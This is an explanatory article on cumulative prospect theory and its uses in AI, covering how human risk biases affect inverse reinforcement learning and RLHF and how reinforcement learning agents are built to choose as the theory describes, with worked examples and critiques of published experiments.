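# Modelling human risk biases in AI agents and in the learning of human values

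## Prospect theory and the task of inferring what people value

Prospect theory is an account of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and treat small probabilities as if they were larger. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of AI research on inferring a reward function, a numerical description of what a person values, from that person's behaviour.

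Prospect theory is relevant to inferring what people value because behaviour is only indirect evidence of values. Someone who turns down a favourable bet may care little about money, or may care about it as much as anyone but dread losing it. A system that learns from such choices needs a model of how values lead to behaviour, and the usual model treats people's mistakes as random. Prospect theory describes systematic patterns in choices about risk, which may or may not be mistakes. Some researchers instead use the theory to build AI agents that choose the way people do.

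### Expected utility and the evidence against it

A utility is a number that stands for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the true probabilities as weights:

EU(A) = Σᵢ p(i) · u(i)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats the rule "choose the act with the highest expected utility" as a normative theory of how people should decide. Classical economics often uses the same rule descriptively, as a theory of how people do decide. The evidence below concerns the descriptive use.

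A person who maximises expected utility can still refuse a fair bet on money if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. But the rule of maximising expected utility forbids any concern with the spread of the utilities themselves. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two coin flips with payoffs in units of utility. One wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The other wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so the rule ranks them as equal, though almost nobody would be indifferent between them.

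The French economist Maurice Allais produced the classic counterexample in 1953. It consists of two choices:

- A: $1 million for certain. B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing. D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer A to B and D to C, but no utility function permits both preferences. Preferring A to B means u($1m) > 0.89·u($1m) + 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u(0), which simplifies to 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u(0). Preferring D to C yields the reverse inequality. People choose this way because they give extra weight to the step from certainty to near-certainty, which expected utility treats like any other change of one percentage point.

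Professional experience does not remove the effect. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, and 53% made the combination of choices that expected utility rules out. This result does not settle whether such people are irrational. A companion encyclopedia entry, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility covers all rational preferences.

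### Cumulative prospect theory

Prospect theory, published in 1979, changed the expected-utility rule in two ways. It assigns values to gains and losses, whereas standard applications of expected utility assign them to final wealth. It then multiplies those values by decision weights instead of probabilities.

The *Prospect Theory* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates the reference point with an example from Kahneman. Anthony has $1 million and Betty has $4 million. Each can choose to end up with $2 million for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility curve, expected utility theory predicts that they will make the same choice, since the final outcomes are identical. Prospect theory predicts that Anthony will probably take the certain $2 million because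 it is a gain for him, and that Betty will gamble because $2 million is a loss for her.

In the 1992 version a value function v converts each gain or loss x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent 0.88 bends the curve slightly, so the step from 100 to 200 matters less than the step from 0 to 100, for both gains and losses. This makes the curve concave for gains, which favours caution, and convex for losses, which favours taking risks. The factor 2.25 is lambda, the measure of loss aversion.

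A weighting function w converts probabilities. It has the same form for gains and losses:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (Tversky and Kahneman write δ for the second number.) With the exponent for gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.055 and a 5% chance about 0.13, while a 90% chance gets only 0.71. The curve is steep near impossibility and near certainty and shallow in between, which is how the theory accounts for Allais's problem.

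The 1979 theory applied w to each probability separately, which can give an inferior gamble a higher value. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of winning $100, which has a weight of 0.19 on the curve above. If this is split into a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, each half gets a weight of 0.13, for a total of 0.26. The person would therefore prefer the split gamble, although it never pays more and sometimes pays less. To avoid this prediction, the theory needed the added assumption that people notice and discard such inferior options before evaluating the rest.

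The 1992 theory avoids the problem by ranking the outcomes and weighting cumulative probabilities, a method that the economist John Quiggin and others had introduced. The decision weight of a gain is

w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing strictly better)

and the weight of a loss follows the same rule from the bottom up, with "at least this badly" and "strictly worse". Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with a die. If the roll is even the player receives that many dollars, and if it is odd the player pays that many. Each result has a probability of 1/6, or 0.167. With the 1992 parameters the top prize of $6 gets a weight of w(1/6) = 0.24, the $4 prize gets w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.10, and the $2 prize gets w(1/2) − w(1/3) = 0.08. The worst loss, $5, gets 0.23. The extra weight therefore goes to the extreme outcomes of a gamble, and a middling outcome with the same probability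 loses weight.

The parameter values come from an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman paid 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford a flat fee of $25 each for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble next to a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The experimenters used these choices to work out the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure sum that the student found as good as the gamble. The median cash equivalents show what Tversky and Kahneman named the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes.

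| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | Risk seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Risk averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk seeking |

The first row describes the attitude to risk behind buying a lottery ticket, and the third describes the one behind buying insurance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern, but their individual answers were noisy. When the same gamble came up again in a later session, the cash equivalents correlated at only about 0.55 across students. The figures 0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69 are medians of separate estimates for each student, so together they describe a composite of the students. Researchers still dispute how well the theory fits people in general. Tversky and Kahneman offered it as a descriptive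 theory and expected any theory of choice to be approximate.

### A coin flip, worked through

Consider a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Its expected value is zero. Under the 1992 parameters:

1. The value of winning is v(100) = 100^0.88 = 57.5.
2. The value of losing is v(−100) = −2.25 × 57.5 = −129.5.
3. The weights are w(0.5) = 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. They add up to less than one, which the theory allows when a gamble mixes gains and losses.
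4. The total is 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −34.6.

The person refuses. The flip becomes acceptable when the prize reaches about $274, where 0.421 · v(x) equals the weighted loss of 58.8. Loss aversion alone would require a prize of $225. The curvature of the value function raises this to about $251, because each dollar beyond $100 adds less value than the one before, and the slightly lower weight on the gain accounts for the rest.

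When Tversky and Kahneman asked the students directly what win would offset an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202, which is less extreme than the standard parameters predict. Anyone who uses those parameters to model a person should expect errors of that size, even for the students whose choices were used to estimate the parameters.

The same set of questions shows how much people's choices depend on the reference point. The students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with another gamble whose loss was $50, and they wanted its prize to be $62 larger to make up for the extra $30 of loss. The experimenters then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that no outcome was a loss. The students now asked for only $29 more in the higher outcome to make up for the same $30 drop in the lower one.

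### Rewards, policies and planners

A coin flip is one isolated choice. A driver crossing a city or a robot crossing a room makes a chain of choices, each of which changes what is possible next. AI researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the parts:

- a set of states, such as the robot's possible positions;
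- a set of actions, such as moving left or right;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), which scores each action in each state;
- a discount factor d between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier history can be ignored. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. It may be deterministic, or it may assign a probability to each action. The best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, and the value V of a state under that policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

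V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + d · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the best available combination of immediate reward and expected future value. This is expected utility over time, with the reward function serving as the utility function.

The equation describes an ideal chooser. To allow for other kinds, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. One planner solves the Bellman equation exactly, while another picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores later rewards, so the two can behave very differently given the same reward function.

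*Human irrationality* (2021) shows how to construct biased planners by altering the Bellman equation one part at a time. Changing the maximum over actions makes the planner commit random mistakes, and letting the probabilities shift with the value of the outcomes distorts its expectations. To model loss aversion, the reward r is transformed so that negative amounts count for more, and the planner then solves the usual problem with the transformed reward.

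### Working back from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy by trial and error. That works for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. For many tasks, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg, nobody knows how to write the reward down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from the behaviour of a person who can do the task and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust describe how economists had been doing something close to this for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice.

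Unlike a copy of the behaviour, a reward function can guide action in situations the demonstrations never covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences. The model captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

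The inference is ambiguous. A reward function that scores everything equally makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but these changes are harmless because they preserve the order of preference. The learner can reduce other ambiguities by watching a person act optimally in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a worse ambiguity, which arises when the planner is also unknown and which no amount of observation can remove.

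### Noisy rationality

The simplest assumption about the planner is that people always choose the best option. It breaks down with the first slip, since a single suboptimal action contradicts the true reward function. The standard repair is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c from a set C as

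P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

The coefficient β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. For two options with rewards 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one with probability 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so these choices reveal only the product of β and the rewards.

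Economists call the formula the multinomial logit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says one reason for its popularity is that it satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the maximum-entropy, or least committal, distribution for a person whose average reward is within some fixed distance of the best.

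With a probability for each choice, the learner can apply Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior belief over reward functions and, after each observed choice, raises the probability of those that made the choice likely:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person demonstrates a path round the rug to the goal, the learner can discount reward functions that favour the rug or disfavour the goal, because the person could have taken any other path. If the person instead compares two paths that both end at the goal, and picks the one that avoids the rug, the learner finds out about the rug but not the goal. Even switching the robot off counts as a choice, in which the person prefers an early stop to whatever the robot was about to do.

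Noisy rationality allows only for random errors. Suppose a bet on a coin toss wins $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails. The expected gain is $50, but the prospect-theory value with the 1992 parameters is about −14, so a person with those parameters consistently refuses the bet. A noisily rational person who values each dollar equally would accept it more than half the time at every β above zero, so no setting of β reproduces consistent refusal. A learner that assumes noisy rationality must therefore explain the refusals through the reward function, and will conclude that the person does not value each dollar equally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally.

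### Learning from comparisons

Many tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate but easy to judge. Here the learner shows two attempts and asks which is better. For a choice between two options the noisy-rationality formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare it to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. One neural network learned to assign each clip a reward so that the formula predicted which clip people preferred, while a second learned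 a policy that maximised the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula in one way, by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They did this because human raters keep making occasional errors even when one clip is far better, whereas in the plain model the chance of error falls towards zero as the gap widens. The correction still treats error as noise. The method has since become widespread as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the Boltzmann assumption remains the standard model of the human in RLHF, usually with a single fixed β for all the feedback.

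### Biased agents, models of biased people, and assistants

Prospect theory can enter an AI system in several places that are easy to confuse. The coin that pays $200 or costs $100 helps distinguish them.

Designers can build human risk biases into an agent's own choices. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, replace the expected cost that a reinforcement learner normally minimises with a cost computed from cumulative prospect theory. They want the agent to navigate around obstacles as a person might. With the 1992 parameters, such an agent would refuse the coin flip. The designers supply the costs, so the agent does not infer anyone's values. It succeeds to the extent that it behaves like a person, which is a doubtful goal for most purposes. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* cautions that a theory that describes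 human choices better is not necessarily the best one for an artificial agent, although an agent that deals with people should take account of how they reason.

A learner that takes account of how people reason holds a model of a biased person. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study robots that move among pedestrians, where a collision is rare but serious. They keep the Bradley-Terry model, writing the probability of preferring action A to action B as a function of β · (V(A) − V(B)), and compare two ways of computing V, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory. A learner that uses cumulative prospect theory can attribute a person's refusal of the coin flip to loss aversion and leave its estimate of what a dollar is worth to that person unchanged. The learner need not be loss-averse in its own decisions, and could accept the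 flip to maximise the expected value of the reward it has inferred.

Whether an AI agent should accept a gamble matters more when the money belongs to someone else. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree on everything that expected utility considers. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that plans their evenings therefore needs a risk attitude as well as their preferences and the odds. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for supplying it. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude, so it would book differently for Nate and Kate. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good outcomes, and its developers set its risk attitude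 or keep it within narrow limits. Human professions differ in a similar way. Bar associations set rules for how lawyers must act for their clients, while personal assistants work this out with their employers.

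## How to build an agent that chooses as prospect theory describes

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) gives a formula for valuing a single gamble, but a reinforcement learning agent faces a long chain of gambles, usually without knowing the odds. To make the agent choose as the theory describes, its designer has to decide what counts as an outcome, what to compare outcomes with, and when to distort the probabilities. Two agents with the same parameters can behave very differently if their designers make these decisions differently.

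### Transforming rewards and setting the reference point

The designer can apply the value function to each reward as it arrives or to the total at the end of a run. Suppose an agent wins 100 on one step and loses 100 on the next. The total is zero, so its value is also zero. If the agent values the two rewards separately with the 1992 parameters, the win counts for 57.5 and the loss for −129.5, so the run scores −72. An agent that values rewards separately will avoid ups and downs even when they cancel out.

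Choosing the reference point takes more thought than it does in a laboratory gamble. If all runs have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect what an ordinary agent chooses, but it changes which outcomes a prospect-theory agent treats as losses. Designers often set the zero of the reward scale for convenience, but here it becomes a psychological assumption about which outcomes people see as gains and which as losses.

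One solution is to set the reference point at what people are used to. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) trained a traffic-light controller and used the delays under fixed-timing lights as the reference point. A wait shorter than usual then counts as a gain, and a longer one counts as a loss.

The reference point can also move. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) tried setting it to a running average of the agent's own payoffs, the payoff the agent has learned to expect, or a running average of its opponent's payoffs. At each step, the running averages keep 95% of the old reference point and add 5% of the latest payoff. An agent that uses the average of its own payoffs gradually stops treating a steady loss as a loss. An agent that uses its opponent's average can count a good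 payoff as a loss because the opponent has been getting more.

Even with a fixed reference point, an agent that values its total reward needs to remember the total so far. For example, suppose the last step offers a fair coin flip to win or lose $100, and the reference point is zero. Under the 1992 parameters, an agent that is $200 ahead refuses the flip, and an agent that is $200 behind accepts it. Both agents have the same options, so a policy that depends only on the present options cannot produce both choices.

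### Why probability weighting breaks the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation is solved backwards from the end of a problem. The values of the last states are averaged to get the values of the states before them, and so on to the start. This works because averaging in stages gives the same answer as averaging once. For example, if a prize requires two successive events, each with a 10% chance, averaging in stages weights the prize by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, which matches its overall chance of 1%.

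With nonlinear weighting, the weight an agent gives a prize depends on whether it distorts the total probability once or the probability at each step. If the prize takes two steps, each with a 10% chance, the total probability is 1%. Under the 1992 weighting function for gains, distorting that total once gives the prize a weight of 0.055, while distorting each step gives 0.186 × 0.186, or about 0.035.

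As a result, an agent's plans can conflict with its later choices, which economists call time inconsistency. Suppose the prize is $1,000, and after the first success the agent may stop and take $200 for certain. At the start, planning to play on is worth 0.055 × v(1,000), or about 24, and planning to stop is worth 0.186 × v(200), or about 20, so the agent plans to play on. After the first success, playing on is worth 0.186 × v(1,000), or about 81, while the certain $200 is worth 106. If the agent recalculates at this point, it takes the money, even though its plan already allowed for the first success. It switches because the $200 is now certain, and the weighting curve gives certain outcomes extra weight relative to probable ones.

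A second consequence is that an agent may do better by choosing at random. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two options is never better than the better option. Under prospect theory it can be. For example, with the 1992 parameters, a lottery ticket with a 20% chance of $100 has a value of 15.0, and one with a 5% chance of $200 has a value of 13.9. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them has a 10% chance of $100 and a 2.5% chance of $200, which together have a value of 16.4. The value is higher because the toss makes each prize less likely, and prospect theory gives extra weight to unlikely prizes.

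*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that the best policy for the CPT value of total reward may need both randomness and memory. But when each action in each state has a fixed reward, the agent needs to know only the present state, the time and the total reward so far.

### Distorting once or at every step

A designer who wants to keep the Bellman equation can apply the distortion at every step, as Lin did in a PhD dissertation. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) contrasts this nested approach with applying CPT to the total return, for which a Bellman equation "seems formidable". The nested approach also removes the conflict between the agent's plans and its later choices. In the example above, if the agent repeats only the probability weighting at each step, playing on is worth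 about 15 at the start and stopping is still worth 20, so the agent plans to stop and does so.

The drawback of distorting probabilities at every step is that the agent's attitude to risk depends on how finely the designer divides time. Suppose that the 1% prize needs ten successive events, each with a chance of about 63%. An agent that distorts only the total probability still gives the prize a weight of 0.055. An agent that distorts at every step gives it a weight of w(0.63) to the tenth power, which is about 0.0008. The first agent overweights the prize more than fivefold and the second underweights it more than tenfold, though both use the same curve.

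The value function can compound in the same way. If the agent applies an exponent of 0.88 at each of ten steps, the final prize has an effective exponent of about 0.28. We can't tell from the theory which method is right, because its parameters come from students' choices between one-stage gambles and sure amounts.

### Risk-sensitive Q-learning

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, distort at every step, but they do it without a weighting function. They start from Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step the agent works out how far the estimate was off:

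error = r + d · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, d is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction α of the error to the old estimate. Shen and colleagues first pass the error through a function u that treats positive and negative errors differently:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · u(error)

The current estimate is a moving reference point, so the agent treats anything better than expected as a gain and anything worse as a loss. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if u is well behaved and the agent keeps trying every action.

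The function u also distorts probabilities. If it exaggerates large errors, a rare big win raises the estimate by more than its probability warrants. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble that pays either 1 or −1. If u squares the size of each error and halves the result for positive errors, a 1% chance of winning is treated as a chance of about 7%. If u instead takes the square root and multiplies the result by 1.5 for negative errors, the same 1% is treated as less than 0.01%.

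As a result, a single function of the error cannot reproduce both prospect theory's value function and its overweighting of small chances of winning. The value function flattens out for larger gains, like the square root, but in this algorithm only a function that steepens, like the square, makes small chances of winning look larger.

Shen and colleagues also fitted their algorithm to human choices. Thirty young adults played 80 rounds of a game in which they were stockbrokers, investing between 0 and 3 euros at each of three steps per round. Bold investments led to better stocks. The boldest path returned 90 per round on average, while the most cautious lost about 10. Seventeen people mostly took the boldest path, six mostly took the most cautious, and seven had no clear preference.

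The researchers compared models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. A model that transformed the rewards, as expected utility would, scored 23 points lower than ordinary Q-learning, and the model that transformed the errors scored 500 points lower. For most participants, the fitted function flattened out in both directions, as prospect theory's value function does. By the reasoning above, a function of that shape makes small chances of winning look smaller, so the experiment supports the theory's value function but not its probability weighting.

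### Maximising the CPT value of total return

The alternative is to give up the Bellman equation and search directly for a policy whose total return has a high CPT value. Prashanth and colleagues used this method in what was, to their knowledge, the first work to combine CPT with reinforcement learning. Since decision weights depend on how an outcome ranks among the others, the agent has to estimate the whole distribution of returns. It runs the same policy many times, sorts the returns and weights each one by its rank. If 100 runs all end in gains, the best return gets a weight of w(0.01) = 0.055 instead of 0.01.

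The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few extreme runs and needs a lot of data. By Prashanth and colleagues' error bound, halving the error with the 1992 curve for gains could take almost ten times as many runs, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

The CPT-SPSA algorithm improves the policy by nudging all the policy's parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction. It estimates the CPT value after each nudge and moves the parameters towards the better result.

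Prashanth and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated traffic lights, using the 1992 parameters. They compared the resulting CPT controller with one that used the value function but no probability weighting, and with one that minimised average delay. The three learned different policies. Over 100 test runs, the CPT controller achieved the highest CPT values and the average-delay controller the lowest, but only the CPT controller had trained on that score. The result shows that the search works, but not whether drivers would prefer the lights it produces.

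Later work made the search more efficient. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes the actions an agent took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Lepel and Barakat prove that a CPT agent can use the same procedure if it replaces each return with a score based on the value function and the slope of the weighting curve at that return's rank. In their simulations on grids of increasing size, this method scaled better than CPT-SPSA. It can still settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even if a better one exists.

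Lepel and Barakat illustrate the resulting behaviour with two small choices. In the first, a safe action gives a reward of 2 and a risky one gives 5 or 0 with equal chances. In the second, the same amounts are losses.

| Agent | Gains: 2, or an even chance of 5 | Losses: 2, or an even chance of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward | Risky | Safe |
| Uses a concave utility function | Safe | Safe |
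| Maximises CPT value | Safe | Risky |

The CPT agent's switch from caution to risk is the reflection effect, which Kahneman and Tversky documented in people. The value function and the reference point are enough to produce it, although Lepel and Barakat present it as a benefit of the full theory. With their exponent of 0.6, a safe gain of 2 is worth 1.52 and a 50% chance of gaining 5 is worth 1.31 (half of 5^0.6), so the agent plays safe even without probability weighting. When the same amounts are losses, the gamble is less bad, so the agent takes it. Loss aversion does not change that choice because it multiplies the value of both options equally.

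They also trained agents to trade Bitcoin on historical data. Agents with lower reference points got higher CPT scores, because more of their returns counted as gains. Scores based on different reference points therefore cannot show which agent traded better.

Some researchers want agents to copy human attitudes to risk to make them safer. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) argues that people take account of rare but serious events, which standard agents handle badly. It trains agents in two steps to maximise the CPT value of a whole episode's reward, and tests them on a simulated robot that moves through a crowd. A suitably configured CPT agent had fewer bad outcomes than an agent that maximised expected reward, and its best outcomes were only slightly worse.

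Prashanth and colleagues offer a related argument about errors in estimated probabilities. Suppose one stock pays $10,000 with an estimated probability of 0.001 and another pays $11 for certain. The second looks slightly better on average. But if the true probability is 0.002, the first is worth almost twice as much. An agent that inflates small probabilities is protected against this mistake, but if the true probability is lower than the estimate, the inflation makes the error worse.

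### Dynamic programming in a grid world

Ramasubramanian and colleagues take the nested approach. At every step, their agent computes the CPT value of the immediate cost plus the discounted value of the next state. They prove that, under certain conditions on the value function, repeating this calculation converges to a unique answer. Their two algorithms, CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic, learn that answer from samples.

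In the larger of their two test environments, the agent crosses a grid with four obstacles. An ordinary square costs 1, and the obstacles cost 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each move goes as intended 90% of the time. The researchers compared their algorithms with ordinary Q-learning and counted the average number of visits to each obstacle per trip:

| Cost of obstacle | Q-learning | CPT-Actor-Critic | CPT-SARSA |
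|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents behave more like a person, who might take a longer route to avoid an obstacle. The numbers are weak evidence for this. The Q-learning agent ran into the lowest-cost obstacle about 30 times per trip, at a total cost of about 300, and its trips usually had a higher cost than those of the CPT agents. An agent that had learned to minimise expected cost should have avoided this, so the Q-learning agent had probably not learned the task properly. The experiment also left out loss aversion, because the value function used the exponent 0.88 but not the multiplier 2.25, and the researchers did not ask any people to cross the grid.

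### Several agents learning together

*Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* (Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies CPT to agents that learn alongside one another. It starts from MADDPG, in which each agent has an actor that chooses its actions and a critic that estimates its return from the actions of all the agents. In the basic version of the paper's algorithm, CPT-MADDPG, the critic still estimates expected return, but the actor's update is multiplied by exp(νΦ), where Φ is the CPT value of recent returns and ν sets the strength of the effect.

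As the formula is written, this factor is a single positive number for each batch of data. It changes the size of the actor's step but not its direction, so the algorithm doesn't clearly move toward the policy with the highest CPT value. This makes the results hard to attribute to prospect theory.

In a simulated chase, the 1992 values for curvature and loss aversion slowed the predator's learning and lowered its average reward. Lalmohammed and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, but the predator earned 10 for a catch and 0 otherwise, so with a reference point of zero it could not lose anything. In a second task, where agents had to spread out over landmarks without colliding, the same values sped up early learning and led to about the same final coverage as ordinary MADDPG. A more loss-averse setting made the agents too cautious to approach the landmarks. When agents could adjust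 their own risk parameters during training, rewards swung widely and never settled.

The last test was an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Each agent privately learned what the item was worth to it, between 0 and 100. Agents trained with CPT mostly bid close to the maximum. They won often and did well at first, but later their average reward fell below zero. Lalmohammed and colleagues compare this with earlier work that uses CPT to explain why people overbid.

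Such bids do not follow from CPT, however. An agent that bids more than the item is worth to it either loses the auction and gets nothing, or wins and loses money. Bidding exactly what the item is worth guarantees a payoff of zero, which is never worse, and CPT never ranks a gamble above one that always does at least as well. The losses are more likely to come from how the agents learned than from a human-like attitude to risk.

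### Prospect-theory agents against expected-utility agents

Waldner and colleagues had agents that follow prospect theory, as stand-ins for people, play against agents that maximise expected reward, as stand-ins for AI systems. They played seven games in which two players each choose between two actions, and each match lasted 50,000 steps. In one version the learning agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and in the other they remembered the last two.

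There were three types of player. The expected-utility learner used ordinary Q-learning. The prospect-theory learner also learned from untransformed rewards, but applied CPT with the 1992 parameters when it chose an action. The informed player knew all the payoffs and did not learn. It assumed that its opponent would make the best response to each action, and chose the action with the highest prospect-theory value given that response.

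| Game | Standard prediction | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both players defect | Almost all pairs defected. In two settings, prospect-theory learners departed from this. |
| Matching pennies | Both players mix 50:50 | Without memory, the expected-utility learner strayed from 50:50 and lost out to the prospect-theory learner. With memory, some players mixed as unevenly as 9:1, but payoffs stayed almost equal. |
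| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or both mix | Most pairs hunted stag, which pays best. Without memory, two expected-utility learners settled for hare. |
| Battle of the sexes | Both choose one player's favourite, or both mix | The prospect-theory learner never earned more than an opponent of another type. |
| Chicken | One player yields, or both mix | Neither type of learner had a clear advantage. Two informed players crashed every time. |
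| Crawford's counterexample | Both players mix 50:50 | Every pair settled on fixed actions. |
| Ochs' game | The players mix 20:80 and 50:50 | Results varied. Without memory, CPT changed almost half of the prospect-theory learner's choices under two of the three reference points. |

Overall, neither type of learner had a consistent advantage. Using CPT often changed how an agent played without changing what it earned.

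The reference point did affect some outcomes. In the battle of the sexes without memory, when the reference point was a running average of payoffs, the prospect-theory learner chose the action with the lower learned value about 10% of the time. The average was far below the learned values of both actions, and the value function is flatter that far from the reference point, so the two actions looked more alike. The effect disappeared when the reference point was based on the learned values.

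Other results have little to do with prospect theory. The informed player compares payoffs that are certain, and the value function never changes their order. An expected-utility player with the same rule would therefore make the same choices, including those that lead to crashes in chicken, where each player assumes that the other will yield. In Crawford's counterexample, prospect-theory players should be unable to sustain the 50:50 mix. Waldner and colleagues treat the fixed actions they observed as confirmation, but two expected-utility learners also failed to find the mix, so the result does not separate the two theories. They suggest that noise in learning may explain the expected-utility learners' failure. They do not offer their model as a prediction of how people and AI systems will behave.

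### What these agents show about people

The stockbroker experiment compared an algorithm with people doing the same task, but the traffic, grid-world, auction and two-player studies did not. They took some or all of their parameters from choices that 25 students made about money in 1992, and applied them to traffic delays, obstacles and points in a game. Their simulations can show what the formulas imply in a given environment and where they lead to odd results, but cannot show that a driver or a bidder would behave the same way. Lepel and Barakat say that they take the value and weighting functions as known, and leave inferring them from people's behaviour to others.

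Even a close match between an agent and a person would not prove that the person's choices have the causes prospect theory describes. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies agents that maximise ordinary expected reward in environments where they can be ruined. Across 495 configurations, these agents were more sensitive to losses than to gains. They also showed a reflection effect. An agent close to ruin chose the safe action when conditions were improving, even though the risky action had the higher immediate expected reward, and chose the risky action when conditions were getting worse, even though the safe action had the lower immediate expected loss.

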